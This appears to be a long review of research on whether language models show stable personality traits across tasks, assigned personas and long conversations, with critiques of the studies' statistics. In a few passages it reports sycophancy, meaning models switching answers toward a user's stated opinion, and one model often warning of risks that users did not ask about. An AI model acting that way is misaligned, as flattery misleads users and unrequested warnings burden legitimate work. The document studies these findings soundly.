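Many of the 79 features measure nearly the same thing, so Zhao and colleagues used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that explain why features rise and fall together. In separate analyses, they found two factors for actions and four for language.

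| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o3 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before it acts | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models |
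| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Energetic | Narrates its checking in cheerful first-person phrases | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most others are near the average |

The features cover less than their names suggest. "Responsible" is unrelated to admitting mistakes, and "talkative" refers to the form of the sentences rather than the amount of text. "Responsible" and "energetic" are the closest to warmth because they cover politeness and positive emotion.

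In one example, models reach the same point in the same programming task, where a build fails because the machine has no compiler. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scores high on "energetic", typically writes that it will check something and then comments on what it finds. GPT-5.1, the least planful model, tends to plan once at the start, if at all, and then run long batches of commands.

To see whether the factors depend on any one type of task, the researchers removed each of the 12 types in turn and repeated the procedure, including the three tests. On average, the new selection of features overlapped with the original by 87% for action features and 94% for language features, where overlap is the number of features in both selections divided by the number in either. They compared factors using a coefficient that equals 1 when two factors weight the features in the same proportions. It averaged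 .99 for both action factors and .91 to .97 for the language factors. The "Absolutist" factor was the least stable, as its coefficient fell to .61 without software engineering and it had no counterpart without dialogue.

This is good evidence that the first five factors don't come from one peculiar kind of task. But the check compares features and factors, so it doesn't show whether an individual model behaves consistently across tasks, which is what a buyer wants to know. A stricter test would score each model on eleven task types and use the scores to predict its behaviour on the twelfth.

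### How much carries over

The six factors are consistent across tasks partly because, before looking for factors, the researchers removed every feature that failed the consistency test, including 61 that were stable within tasks. The study therefore shows that some tendencies carry over, but it can't show that most do. Counting features doesn't settle that question either, because one tendency can count as several features. For example, planning early, midway and late in a run are separate features, but a model that plans at every step will score high on all three.

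Zhao and colleagues set the threshold for the consistency test at 0.3 because correlations in research on people rarely exceed it. The threshold matches Mischel's ceiling but is easier to reach, because his figure mostly describes single acts, while each average here usually covers ten or more runs.

For the 79 surviving features, the median correlation between task types is .49, and the highest is .73, for words about belonging to a group. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of .49 means that the model that scores higher on one type of task will also score higher on another about 66% of the time. These correlations are probably somewhat too high, since some features will have passed partly by luck. A correlation over four models is very noisy. Averaging over as many as 66 pairs of tasks reduces the noise, but less than it would if the pairs didn't share many of the same runs.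 Shuffling the models' names within each task and repeating the tests would show how many features pass by chance.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the fairer measure to compare with correlations between single acts. It is roughly the correlation between two runs by the same model, and runs on different tasks should correlate no more highly than that. The median ICC among the 79 features is only .20, even though the search was designed to find consistent features. One run therefore predicts the next less well than Mischel's .30 would suggest, while averages over many runs predict behavior much better. Epstein found the same contrast in people.

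The adjustment also limits the study to rank-order consistency. If every model's share of steps with a stated plan is 20 percentage points higher in science than in web browsing, subtracting the task effect removes that difference. The results, including the ICC, would therefore be the same whether mean-level consistency was high or low.

The 12 task types are less varied than they sound. More than half of the analysed runs (14,296 of 27,803) come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents work at a command line. These runs cover six of the types, including science, security and software engineering. A model that plans its commands in both a security task and a science task is working on different subjects, but in the same kind of environment. Evidence that a tendency holds both when a model codes and when it talks with a customer would be more valuable, but the study contains far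 fewer customer conversations.

Subtracting a harness effect also doesn't remove everything the harness does, because it assumes that a harness shifts all models equally. Gringras found one that made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so. If a model mostly ran in one harness, its own reaction to that harness could appear across tasks and be mistaken for a trait.

### Are the scores accurate?

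The action features depend on labels from gpt-oss-120b, which agree poorly with a human's. On 56 steps that a person also labelled, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was .30 overall, .22 for planning and .14 for reasoning. The labelling model found planning in 22 of the steps and the person in 11. Random mistakes would mostly average out, but a model that often writes "Next, I will…" might receive extra planning labels on every task and so look consistently planful because of its phrasing.

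Almost every OpenAI model scores below average on "planful". This may be partly because OpenAI doesn't reveal the full reasoning of models such as o3, so any planning in the hidden part would be missing from the logs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1, which produces no hidden reasoning before answering, also scores well below average, at −1.10.

The list of scores allows a small test of reliability because Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice, once with its release date in the name and once without. The two entries almost certainly refer to the same model. Scores are in standard deviations across models, so two randomly chosen models would typically differ by about 1.1. The two entries differ by only 0.3 to 0.7 on the first five factors, which is encouraging, but on "absolutist" they score 2.38 and −0.66, a gap of three standard deviations. One pair is weak evidence, but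 together with the leave-one-out results it is reason enough not to call any model absolutist.

Much of the consistency may also reflect differences between old and new models. Scores on "Responsible" correlate at −.68 with release date. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 4.33 and GPT-4o scores 3.23, while three of the newest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, score between −0.8 and 0.9. An older model that says "please" in every task raises the correlation between tasks, so the correlation may well be lower among current models alone.

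The factors barely predict how models describe themselves. Zhao and colleagues compared them with scores on a Big Five questionnaire and found a correlation of only .07 between "energetic" and extraversion. "Responsible" and agreeableness correlated negatively, though a positive correlation was expected. The reported p-values imply a sample of about 65 models, so the 95% interval around .07 runs from roughly −.18 to .31 and just includes the .30 that is typical for people. Still, none of the matching pairs correlated well. This is unsurprising, because Meyer and colleagues traced much of the difference between models' questionnaire scores to response bias.

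### Five scenarios for one description

An older study shows that a model's average score may predict a single choice poorly. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test called TRAIT, built from 71 questionnaire items on the Big Five, Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-4 expanded the items into 1,600 more specific descriptions, such as preferring sociable hobbies to solitary ones, and wrote five scenarios for each. In one scenario, a user walks to clear their head but finds that inviting friends spoils the peace. For each scenario, the model has to recommend one of four actions, two of which suit a person high on the trait and two a person low on it.

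A model with a firm preference for sociable hobbies would recommend them in all five scenarios. The table compares the results for eight models of the time with those expected from five coin tosses.

| High-trait choices in five scenarios | Agreeableness | Extraversion | Narcissism | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or all five | 11.7% | 13.9% | 61.2% | 6.3% |
| One or four | 36.4% | 32.9% | 22.2% | 31.3% |
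| Two or three | 51.9% | 53.1% | 16.6% | 62.5% |

For agreeableness and extraversion, the models' choices were much closer to an even split than to a fixed preference. This doesn't mean the choices were random, since a sensible adviser would also recommend company to a lonely person and solitude to someone who wants peace and quiet.

Some of the variation must come from wording, though. When Lee and colleagues merely paraphrased the Big Five questions in TRAIT, 24.5% of the answers changed. In the worst case, about half of the questions would be pure coin tosses for the model and the rest perfectly stable, and wording alone would then produce a split of two or three in about 31% of the descriptions. The observed figures are above 50%, so the scenarios probably had an effect of their own. (The 24.5% is an average over five traits and eight models, and swapping the order of the options changed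 even more answers, 33.5%, so the margin is less comfortable than it looks.)

The uniform answers on narcissism can also arise without a firm preference. A model that picks a narcissistic option 10% of the time, whatever the scenario, will give the same kind of answer in all five scenarios 59% of the time. Developers train models to avoid such answers, and Lee and colleagues found that this training lowers scores on all three unpleasant traits. Avoiding boasts is therefore predictable behaviour but hardly a trait, since nearly every model does it.

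Models' average scores were much more stable than their individual choices. TRAIT has 1,000 questions per trait, so a model's share of high-trait choices has a sampling error of at most about 1.6 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that GPT-4 was more agreeable than GPT-3.5 on this test, but a user can infer little from it about what either model would recommend on a particular occasion.

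### When all models shift together

Seeing the common shifts that Zhao's adjustment removes requires a study that gives several models the same choices in different tasks. Trhlik and colleagues did this in a second experiment with their five models and writing tasks. They asked which of two countries has, for example, better "vibes", cooler people or a higher life expectancy, and repeated the question while the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a neutral condition, the model got only the question. They did not assign it a persona.

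Compared with its own average, each of the five models ranked countries of the Global South higher when writing for a video blog and countries of the Global North higher in the neutral condition. The gap between the two groups changed by an average of 1.9 places in a ranking of 15 on matters of taste, but by only 0.4 on democracy and life expectancy, where facts constrain the answer.

For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the writing task produced a statistically significant difference more often (22 of 60 comparisons) than paraphrasing (3 of 30) or changing the sampling temperature (8 of 150). These counts measure how often a difference was detectable, not how large it was, but they can be compared because they come from the same test on the same model.

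The neutral condition, a question without a task, is itself a situation, and not a particularly typical one. This matters for anyone who wants a model's "real" preferences, free of any task. In the other experiment, on the value of different outcomes, the neutral condition was the second most unusual of the five, after the Reddit post. The models also wrote more formally in it, much as they did in school essays.

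### Claude in real conversations

Testers chose the tasks in all these studies. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) instead examined what people asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in February 2025. It covered the 308,210 conversations, from a random sample of 700,000, in which the answer called for judgement and not just facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 91% of the conversations in the original sample, so the results mostly describe one model. The same model labelled the values in each answer, counting as a value any consideration about what is good or important that appeared to guide the answer.

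"Values in the Wild" found 3,307 values in a sample of Claude's conversations with users. A few were common, led by helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%), while three quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than one conversation in 2,500. Many depended on the request. Healthy boundaries came up disproportionately often in advice on relationships, historical accuracy in discussions of controversial events, and human agency in debates about AI governance.

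The values Claude expressed also depended on the user's values. Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of cases when it supported the user's values, for example by responding to authenticity with authenticity, and in 1.2% of cases when it strongly resisted them. When a user wanted to deceive, Claude expressed honesty and harm prevention.

This dependence on the request comes partly from how the values are labeled. Some labels apply mainly to certain tasks, such as historical accuracy, which a model has little opportunity to express when writing a birthday card. The list also counts patient autonomy, learner autonomy and team autonomy as separate values, so a model that respected autonomy equally in a clinic, a classroom and an office would seem to change its values each time. Broader labels would make the same conversations look more consistent.

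Huang and colleagues conclude that the most common values also vary least across tasks. They measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across tasks divided by the mean. Transparency had the lowest, at 1.23, followed by helpfulness at 1.30. Even these two values varied widely, since their standard deviations were larger than their means. Rare values also get a high coefficient from chance alone. If each task has 100 conversations, a value that appears in 1% of conversations has a coefficient of about 1.0 without any real differences between tasks, compared with 0.2 for a value that appears in 20%. The link between how common a value is and how little it varies may therefore partly result from how the coefficient is calculated.

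Because the study covered essentially one model, it could not show whether Claude differs from other models consistently across tasks. A July 2026 successor, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, compares three Claude models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, in 309,815 conversations spread evenly over 20 languages. The researchers merged the values into 339 broader ones, looked for groups that appear together, and found four axes, including one from deference to caution and another from warmth to rigour. They controlled statistically for the task, the topic and the user's values. The axes account for about 15% of the remaining variation, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

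The models differed in ways that users would recognise, but the differences were small. Sonnet 4.6 was the warmest and Opus 4.7 the most cautious, often warning of risks that users had not asked about. Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were 0.14 and 0.09 towards deference, so the choice of model accounts for only about 3% of the variance on this axis. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 is more cautious than one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time. These three models come from one company and may resemble each other more than Zhao's 80 do.

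Claude's values also shifted with the language, towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and towards rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic notes that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of its quality. The model averages combine all languages and tasks, so they can't show whether Sonnet 4.6 remains the warmest in every language or kind of task. Another weakness is that Sonnet 4.6 assigned all the labels, including those for its own conversations. According to The Decoder, Anthropic checked the labels by hand and with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out bias between languages.

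## Assigned personas in different situations

If a shop's system prompt tells its assistant to be cheerful and a customer starts shouting about a refund, the persona may dissolve, meaning the assistant drops its cheerfulness and writes like any model without a persona. Or the persona may be rigid, meaning the assistant plays it the same way everywhere and keeps joking as the customer gets angrier. A tester can detect a dissolved persona by checking whether cheerful and grumpy versions of the assistant sound alike in the same dispute, and a rigid one by checking whether the cheerful version sounds the same in small talk as in the dispute.

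A persona can adapt to a situation and still differ from other personas. If a cheerful assistant's warmth falls from 6 in small talk to 4 in a dispute, and a grumpy assistant's falls from 3 to 1, both have adapted, but the cheerful one is still 3 points warmer.

### One trait in four conversations

Han, Kwon and Gratch assigned an agent a high or low level of one Big Five trait at a time, using a short list of adjectives. The agreeable agent was "kind, cooperative, compassionate, warm, trusting, empathetic", and the disagreeable one was critical, argumentative, harsh, cold, suspicious and hostile. In four tasks, this agent talked to a second agent that had no persona. In ice-breaking, it answered three casual questions. In the negotiation, it played an angry buyer seeking a refund from a seller who wanted a bad review removed. In the group decision, the two agents ranked five artworks to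 save from a museum fire, starting from opposite orders. In the empathetic dialogue, it replied to someone in distress, for example after failing an exam again.

The judge model, which knew the task, separated high from low versions best in ice-breaking and the group decision, and less well in the other two tasks. A trained classifier that saw only the text also found the clearest contrast in ice-breaking and a weaker one in the negotiation, so the judge's weaker separation in the negotiation can't come entirely from adjusting its scores for conflict. Unlike the judge, the classifier also found a weaker contrast in the group decision.

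Some of the steady word counts suggest a rigid persona. Disagreeable agents had the same score for swear words, 1.0, when they comforted someone as when they demanded a refund. Sentence length did change. Extraverted agents averaged 17.6 words per sentence in ice-breaking and introverted ones 14.2, but in the negotiation the figures were 15.5 and 14.0. The gap more than halved, mostly because the extraverts wrote shorter sentences. (The counts need some caution. Agents high in neuroticism are listed with fewer negative-emotion words than agents low in it, which is the reverse of what one would expect, so the labels may have been swapped.)

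The agents' decisions in the negotiation showed a different pattern. A buyer's concession was defined as 100% minus the refund it asked for. By the last turns, agreeable buyers had conceded over 40%, while disagreeable and neurotic buyers stayed below 10% for most of the dialogue. Buyers with an openness or extraversion persona ended at about 20 to 25%. In the group decision, the measure was the sum of the changes in rank since the start, so an agent that fully adopted its partner's order would score 12. Agreeable and open agents reached about 6 or 7, while agents low in those traits stayed below 3.

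The share of dialogues that ended in agreement also differed by persona and task.

| Persona trait | Negotiation, high / low | Group decision, high / low |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% / 0% | 90% / 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% / 0% | 50% / 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% / 20% | 80% / 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% / 0% | 90% / 70% |
| Neuroticism | 0% / 10% | 90% / 30% |

The paper doesn't report how many dialogues it ran, but its rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests ten per condition. If so, the agreeable agents' lead of 90% to 70% is nine agreements to seven, which could easily be chance. Only the neuroticism gap in the group decision would be statistically significant (p = 0.02), and it is one of ten comparisons. The task clearly mattered more than the persona, since agreement was rare in the negotiation and common in the group decision for every persona.

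### Adaptation or override

Han and colleagues interpret their results as the kind of flexibility that whole trait theory describes in people, because the changes were coherent and fitted the social goal of each task. They add that further work is needed to show whether the changes are adaptive in the way human changes are.

A weaker contrast in the negotiation could also mean that the task overrides the prompt. A model told to demand a refund has a lot to write about refunds, whatever adjectives describe its persona, so introverts and extraverts may sound alike. The case for override is stronger in the empathetic dialogue, because the task calls for an understanding, supportive reply. This conflicts with a disagreeable agent's instruction to be harsh, so an agent that becomes gentler may be following the task instead.

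Agreeableness provides the best evidence that the negotiation did not override the assigned personas. Agreeable and disagreeable buyers conceded very different amounts, so that persona still had an effect, even though the personas in general were harder for the judge to tell apart there. The trait may have shown in the agent's decisions instead of its manner. A kind-hearted buyer might behave this way, but describing an agent as "cooperative" is also close to telling it to concede.

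Whole trait theory can't settle the question by itself, because it allows for either a wide or a narrow distribution of states. A sharper test would first predict in which situations a trait should show. Han and colleagues cite research in which extraverted people become more assertive in competitive settings, and their judge's scale counts assertiveness as extraversion. On that account, a dispute should change how extraversion is expressed without making it much harder to detect.

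The design also lacks a buyer with no persona, since the neutral agent always played the partner. Suppose the warmth of a buyer with no persona falls by 2 points between small talk and the dispute. If the agreeable and disagreeable buyers also fall by 2 points, the change comes from the task and the personas' effect has persisted. If both end up at the same level as the buyer with no persona, the task has overridden the personas. The study would also need people to play the same four tasks, because we can't claim that the variation is human-like without knowing how much people vary.

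### Described places and life events

A tester can also describe a new situation to the model and repeat a questionnaire. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with six places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as marriage or losing a job. They tested four models and two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, on a 60-item Big Five questionnaire that scores each trait from 12 to 60.

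Without an assigned persona, the agent frameworks generally shifted most when the place changed. AutoGen's conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several places, while GPT-4o-mini's typically fell by about 2. AutoGen ran on GPT-4o-mini in this study, so the difference must come from the harness or the way it presented the test. Life events also caused large shifts in the plain models. When the scenario described a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism rose by 11.6 points and its extraversion fell by 10.3. Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness and agreeableness each fell by more than 12 points.

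These sizes are uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports shifts of up to 10 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash in some places, but the model's average coefficients for places are 0.06 or less in its table. Claude's coefficient for divorce is 0.07, close to the human figure of 0.05, although the text describes some of the largest drops in the study. The human figures come from other research that used other scales. For life events, they describe lasting changes in people's lives, which are not comparable to a model having just read one sentence about a divorce.

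The prompt also encourages the model both to change its answers, by telling it to "immerse yourself fully in this situation", and to repeat them, by showing it its earlier scores and some of its earlier answers. If its answer to "I often feel tense" then changes, the new answer may describe how a divorced person would feel, and the model's manner towards a user might not change at all.

Yu and colleagues tested assigned personas only on GPT-4o-mini. In a neutral setting, the high-neuroticism persona scored 55.1 for neuroticism and the low one scored 13.5. The high-extraversion persona scored 52.5 for extraversion and the low one scored 20.9. After a divorce, the low-neuroticism persona's score rose by up to 6.2 points and the high one's fell by 2.7, leaving about four fifths of the gap. For extraversion, the high persona's score fell by 3.3 points and the low one's rose by 0.7, leaving nearly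 90% of the gap.

The personas therefore persisted, at least on the questionnaire. The low-neuroticism persona also changed only about half as much as the model did without a persona. Yu and colleagues conclude that high settings constrain personality change and low settings amplify it, but much of the pattern could come from the limits of the scale. A persona that scores 13.5 can hardly become less neurotic, since the minimum is 12, and one that scores 55.1 has little room to become more so, so any disturbance would tend to move both towards the middle.

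### Personas in questionnaires and in tasks

A persona can stay consistent across every situation in a questionnaire and still have little effect on what a model does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire answers with behavior in 12 instruction-tuned models, from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers gave each model either an agreeable persona or one with good self-control, using three prompting styles, and compared it with the model's default setting.

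To measure sycophancy, they asked about a moral dilemma, then asked again with a user's opposing opinion before the question, and counted how often the answer changed. They expected the agreeable persona to change its answer more often, since agreeable people tend to conform. For the self-regulated persona, they used a card game that measures risk-taking. The player chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. People with more self-control usually take fewer risks.

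The analysis used logistic regression to measure how well a score predicts whether the model had been given the persona. A coefficient of β means that a one-standard-deviation rise in the score multiplies the odds that the model had the persona by exp(β). For self-reported agreeableness, β was about 3.6 to 4.4, which multiplies the odds by roughly 37 to 81. For sycophancy, β was between −0.05 and 0.32, a factor of 1.4 at most, and was significant in only some prompting styles. For self-reported self-regulation, β was 2.2 to 2.9, while for risk-taking it was −0.14 to 0.20 and never significant.

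This is good evidence that a questionnaire can't confirm that a persona works. A model told to be kind will agree that it is kind, because the questionnaire item nearly repeats the prompt. The evidence that personas don't affect behaviour is weaker, because the study used only one task for each persona and neither task calls for the trait the persona describes. A kind person can keep a moral judgement when someone disagrees, and a careful player may turn over many cards if the odds are good. In the refund dispute, where the adjective "cooperative" applied directly to the decision, agreeable and disagreeable agents did behave differently.

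*The Personality Illusion* also tested for links between self-reports and behaviour when the models had no trait persona. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, and only 52% of those were in the direction human research predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. A model's description of itself is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour with or without a persona. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model.

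### When the persona hardly varies

Researchers who use models to stand in for people worry more about rigid personas, because real people change with the setting. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* measured how much people change, using three Reddit posts from each of 1,667 people, with each person's posts taken from different forums. GPT-4o answered questionnaires on personality, values, motivation and risk as if it had written each post, which gave 26 scores per post. About 73% of the variance in scores was between posts by the same person, and 27% was between people.

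The 73% appears to include very large measurement error. The researchers scored each post in two ways, using word lists and a model's reading of the text. Across posts, the two scores for the same trait correlated at only .06 on average.

The 27% is too high as well, as the researchers acknowledge, because an average over three posts still contains a good deal of chance. Suppose the users don't differ at all and single posts vary with variance σ². The users' averages will still vary, with variance σ²/3. If a researcher takes this for real differences between people, the between-person share comes out as

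(σ²/3) / (σ²/3 + σ²) = 0.25.

The reported shares for the 26 combined scores are between 25% and 30%, close to what this calculation gives for users who are all alike. The researchers argue that noise would have made the shares vary more from trait to trait. With 1,667 users, however, noise would produce a share close to 25% for every trait.

*Personas Are Not People*, a follow-up by two of the same researchers, corrects for this and puts the between-person share at about 1% for the Big Five. The share is probably this low because three posts scored by a model are weak evidence of a person's usual behaviour, not because people have almost no traits on Reddit. By the formula for the reliability of averages, a share of 1% would mean that averages over 35 posts correlate at only .26, whereas Fleeson's weekly averages correlated at about .9. The posts do contain some information about the setting,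 since with both scoring methods those in a suicide-support forum scored higher on neuroticism and those in a personal-finance forum scored higher on achievement.

The same study then tested whether models vary enough. The researchers used the posts to derive six psychological profiles, such as "distressed and vulnerable" or "driven and assertive". They put 127 questions to GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B under each profile and once without one. A program scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as identical. The average similarity was .77 for Llama, .82 for GPT-4o and .85 for Qwen. Any profile changed the answers somewhat, but the choice of profile made no significant difference (p = .054).

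The researchers call the models "state-blind" and describe an assistant that gives a panicking student and a confident one the same advice. But they prompted the model to answer as the person in the profile, so the experiment tested role-play, not how a model treats different users. The similarity figures are also hard to interpret. A nervous person and a bold one would probably both say that you should return extra change to a cashier, and two answers about the same cashier will have similar meanings anyway. The study lacks repeated answers under one profile, which would have shown how similar answers are when nothing changes. It therefore suggests that these models played the profiles too much alike, but doesn't show by how much.

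### Identity as something a situation activates

To make personas respond less uniformly across situations, *Personas Are Not People* proposes storing several identities for each person, such as parent, employee or sceptic. The situation determines which one the model acts out. Suppose a city tests a flood alert on simulated residents. A real resident may ignore a text message from the city but leave at once when a neighbour knocks. A single persona that includes "distrusts authorities" may reject every version of the alert, while one that omits the distrust may accept them all.

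The paper includes a proof that a fixed persona cannot reproduce what is specific to one person's reactions. Let Δ be the part of a person's reaction to a situation that remains after removing whatever is typical of people of the same type. The proof assumes that the persona contains no information about Δ and that the choice of situation reveals none either. The simulated reactions then have a covariance of zero with Δ, however large the model is. If the persona reveals a little information, ε₁, and the situation a little, ε₂, the covariance can be no larger than

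4M² √((ε₁ + ε₂)/2),

where M is a limit on the size of the reactions.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions are strong. A fixed persona such as "quiet at work, loud with old friends" contains exactly the information that the proof rules out. The paper acknowledges that such personas fall outside the result. The proposed alternative also stores a fixed set of identities for each person, so any advantage must come from the set's contents. Writing reactions to situations into an ordinary persona might work as well.

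In the first test, Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the Reddit users in three ways. When the prompt included a fixed trait, 91% of the variance in its ratings was between persons, and mentioning the forum lowered this to 80%. When the situation selected the identities, the average fell to 28%, or 42% if we exclude neuroticism, which had an impossible value of −25%.

The 91% figure is the clearest sign of a rigid persona in any of these studies. In Yost and colleagues' police scenarios, however, the persona explained less than 4% of the variance in the simulated officers' choice of action. A model can give a rating by restating the trait in its prompt, but it has to consider the scenario to choose an action.

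Moving from 91% towards the target of 1% may not be an improvement, because most of the human variation in these scores may be noise. A simulation could approach 1% by adding random numbers to its ratings. The paper also applies a more demanding check, which is whether a simulated person reacts to a situation as that particular person did. The correlations were .026 and .025 for the two fixed designs and .004 for the new one. The test could not reliably detect correlations below about .04, so none of the designs passed, and the results don't show which is better.

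The second test used a published survey of 829 Black adults in the United States about advertisements for a clinical trial. Relative to an advertisement about contributing to science, one about blood pressure tended to get a less favourable response from people with either high or low trust in the healthcare system than from people with neutral trust. The researchers checked whether 6,632 simulated respondents reproduced the direction of six such effects. Fixed personas matched five, but none when the prompt included one extra sentence naming the advertisement's theme. The new design matched two, while guessing would match three on average.

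The new design failed because of how it chose identities, although the model did change its behaviour when told which identity was active. When the researchers switched a simulated person to the identity of a medical sceptic, its rating of an advertisement's appeal fell by 1.76 points on a five-point scale. But their rule made this identity more likely as trust fell, so it couldn't produce lower ratings at both low and high trust. The work has not yet shown how to choose the right identity.

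### Standards for different uses

A shop that gives its AI assistant a cheerful persona mainly needs it to behave acceptably in every situation with customers. The shop can set a range of acceptable behaviour for each situation, such as lively in small talk and calm but polite in a dispute, and check the assistant's replies against it. Losing part of the persona may be harmless if the model falls back on ordinary politeness, whereas a model that keeps to the persona rigidly could joke with a grieving customer. Human variability is not a suitable standard for this use, because a human shop assistant might well lose her temper.

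A role-played character has to remain distinguishable from other characters in the same scene. The rank-order tests of Tolkien's characters measure this for values. The character's behavior also has to change between scenes in ways that fit the character. Sauron can be charming when he wants something, so a model that makes him equally menacing in every scene plays him badly. Testers therefore need scenes in which readers who know the books agree on how a character would behave. They also need to put a model without a persona in the same role, to see how much the scene itself affects behavior. They need a separate test of whether the model stays in character through a long conversation.

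Simulated populations need to be compared with real people in the same situations. *Personas Are Not People* argues that checking whether personas follow their written profiles is fair when the aim is to cover many kinds of customer or to predict individual attitudes. For predicting how people react to something new, it recommends three further comparisons: the share of variance between persons, the size of the person-by-situation interaction, and how closely each simulated person matches the real one. All three require human data with many observations per person and reliable scores, which three Reddit posts per person can't provide. For the flood alert, the city office would need data on how the same residents responded to several kinds of warning.

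## Change during a conversation

By the tenth exchange with a customer, a model working as a shop's assistant has written about half of the messages it reads before answering. The model therefore helps create the situation it responds to. A curt reply may annoy the customer, whose annoyed answer may prompt another curt reply. PERSIST showed that even a history of one-digit questionnaire answers can change a model's later answers, and a real conversation contains much more that could affect them.

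Drift is a gradual change as the number of turns grows, for example when an assistant becomes slightly less cheerful with every reply, whatever the user writes. Carry-over is the effect of an earlier topic on a later reply. For example, a user who orders flowers for a funeral and then asks about a printer cable may get a solemn answer about the cable. Accommodation is a shift towards the user's style, for example when the assistant shortens its sentences because the user writes in fragments.

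A tester can't separate drift, carry-over and accommodation using an ordinary chat log. An assistant may be cooler at turn 20 than at turn 1 because the conversation is longer, because the topic has moved to a refund, or because the customer has become brusque. To detect drift, the tester can ask one fixed question at set turns, each time in a copy of the conversation so that the question can't influence what follows. To detect carry-over, the tester can ask the same question after equally long conversations on unrelated topics. To detect accommodation, the tester needs scripted users who make the same requests in the same order, some chatty and some terse.

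### Losing hold of an instruction

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, let two copies of one model talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, so one might have to answer in French while the other had to be very happy. The researchers then went back to each round and replaced the user's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program scored how well the answer followed the system prompt, from 0 to 1. The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, covering languages, answer formats, facts to remember, multiple-choice answers and characters to play.

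In a test of 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its prompt less and less as each conversation went on. GPT-3.5 followed its prompt better, but its score still fell by 10%. Llama 2 also began to follow the prompt of the copy it was talking to, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages. This looks like accommodation, and it happened in the same conversations as the drift. The researchers repeated the test with a user that had no system prompt, and concluded that the user's system prompt had not caused the drift.

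They suggest a cause that they call attention decay. To compute its next token, a language model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. If the model spread its attention evenly, a system prompt of n tokens in a context of t tokens would get a share of

π = n / t,

which shrinks with every new token. In the part of Llama 2 7B that Li and colleagues plot, the share instead stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. The length of the text alone therefore doesn't explain the decay.

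The researchers also raised the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and scaled down the other weights to match. At k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Llama 2 70B then followed its prompt better but was somewhat less accurate on a general-knowledge test. This doesn't prove that attention decay causes drift, because more attention may make an instruction work better even if something else had weakened it. Li and colleagues say that they observed the two only together. Most of their prompts also have little to do with traits, and a model that stops answering in French as instructed may be as warm as before.

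### Back to the default character

*Persistent Personas?* tested seven models, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Each model played eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and also talked without a persona. The user interviewed the character about its life in one set of dialogues and asked for practical help in the other, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers cut every dialogue at ten points and asked their test questions after each cut.

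The characters faded in both sets, and faster when the user wanted practical help. Their Big Five scores moved away from the characters' reference scores and towards those of the same model without a persona. The researchers also used a program that finds word patterns distinguishing two groups of texts. By the last round, it found 41% fewer patterns separating the persona answers from the ordinary ones (95% confidence interval 37% to 46%). All the dialogues fitted within the models' context windows (the most text a model can take in), so lack of room did not cause the fading. Larger models lost less of the persona, but even the largest lost a statistically significant amount.

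This is good evidence of drift towards the default, because the researchers fixed the user's messages in advance, so no user could react to the character. Kovač and colleagues similarly found that their Tolkien characters approached the model's neutral profile. Few users will see the end state, though, because these dialogues are longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations.

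Attention decay could explain the fading, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy may also contribute, because training rewards models for agreeable, expected answers. Attention decay should weaken a kind persona and a cruel one in roughly the same proportion, whereas sycophancy should weaken the cruel one faster.

### Away from the default character

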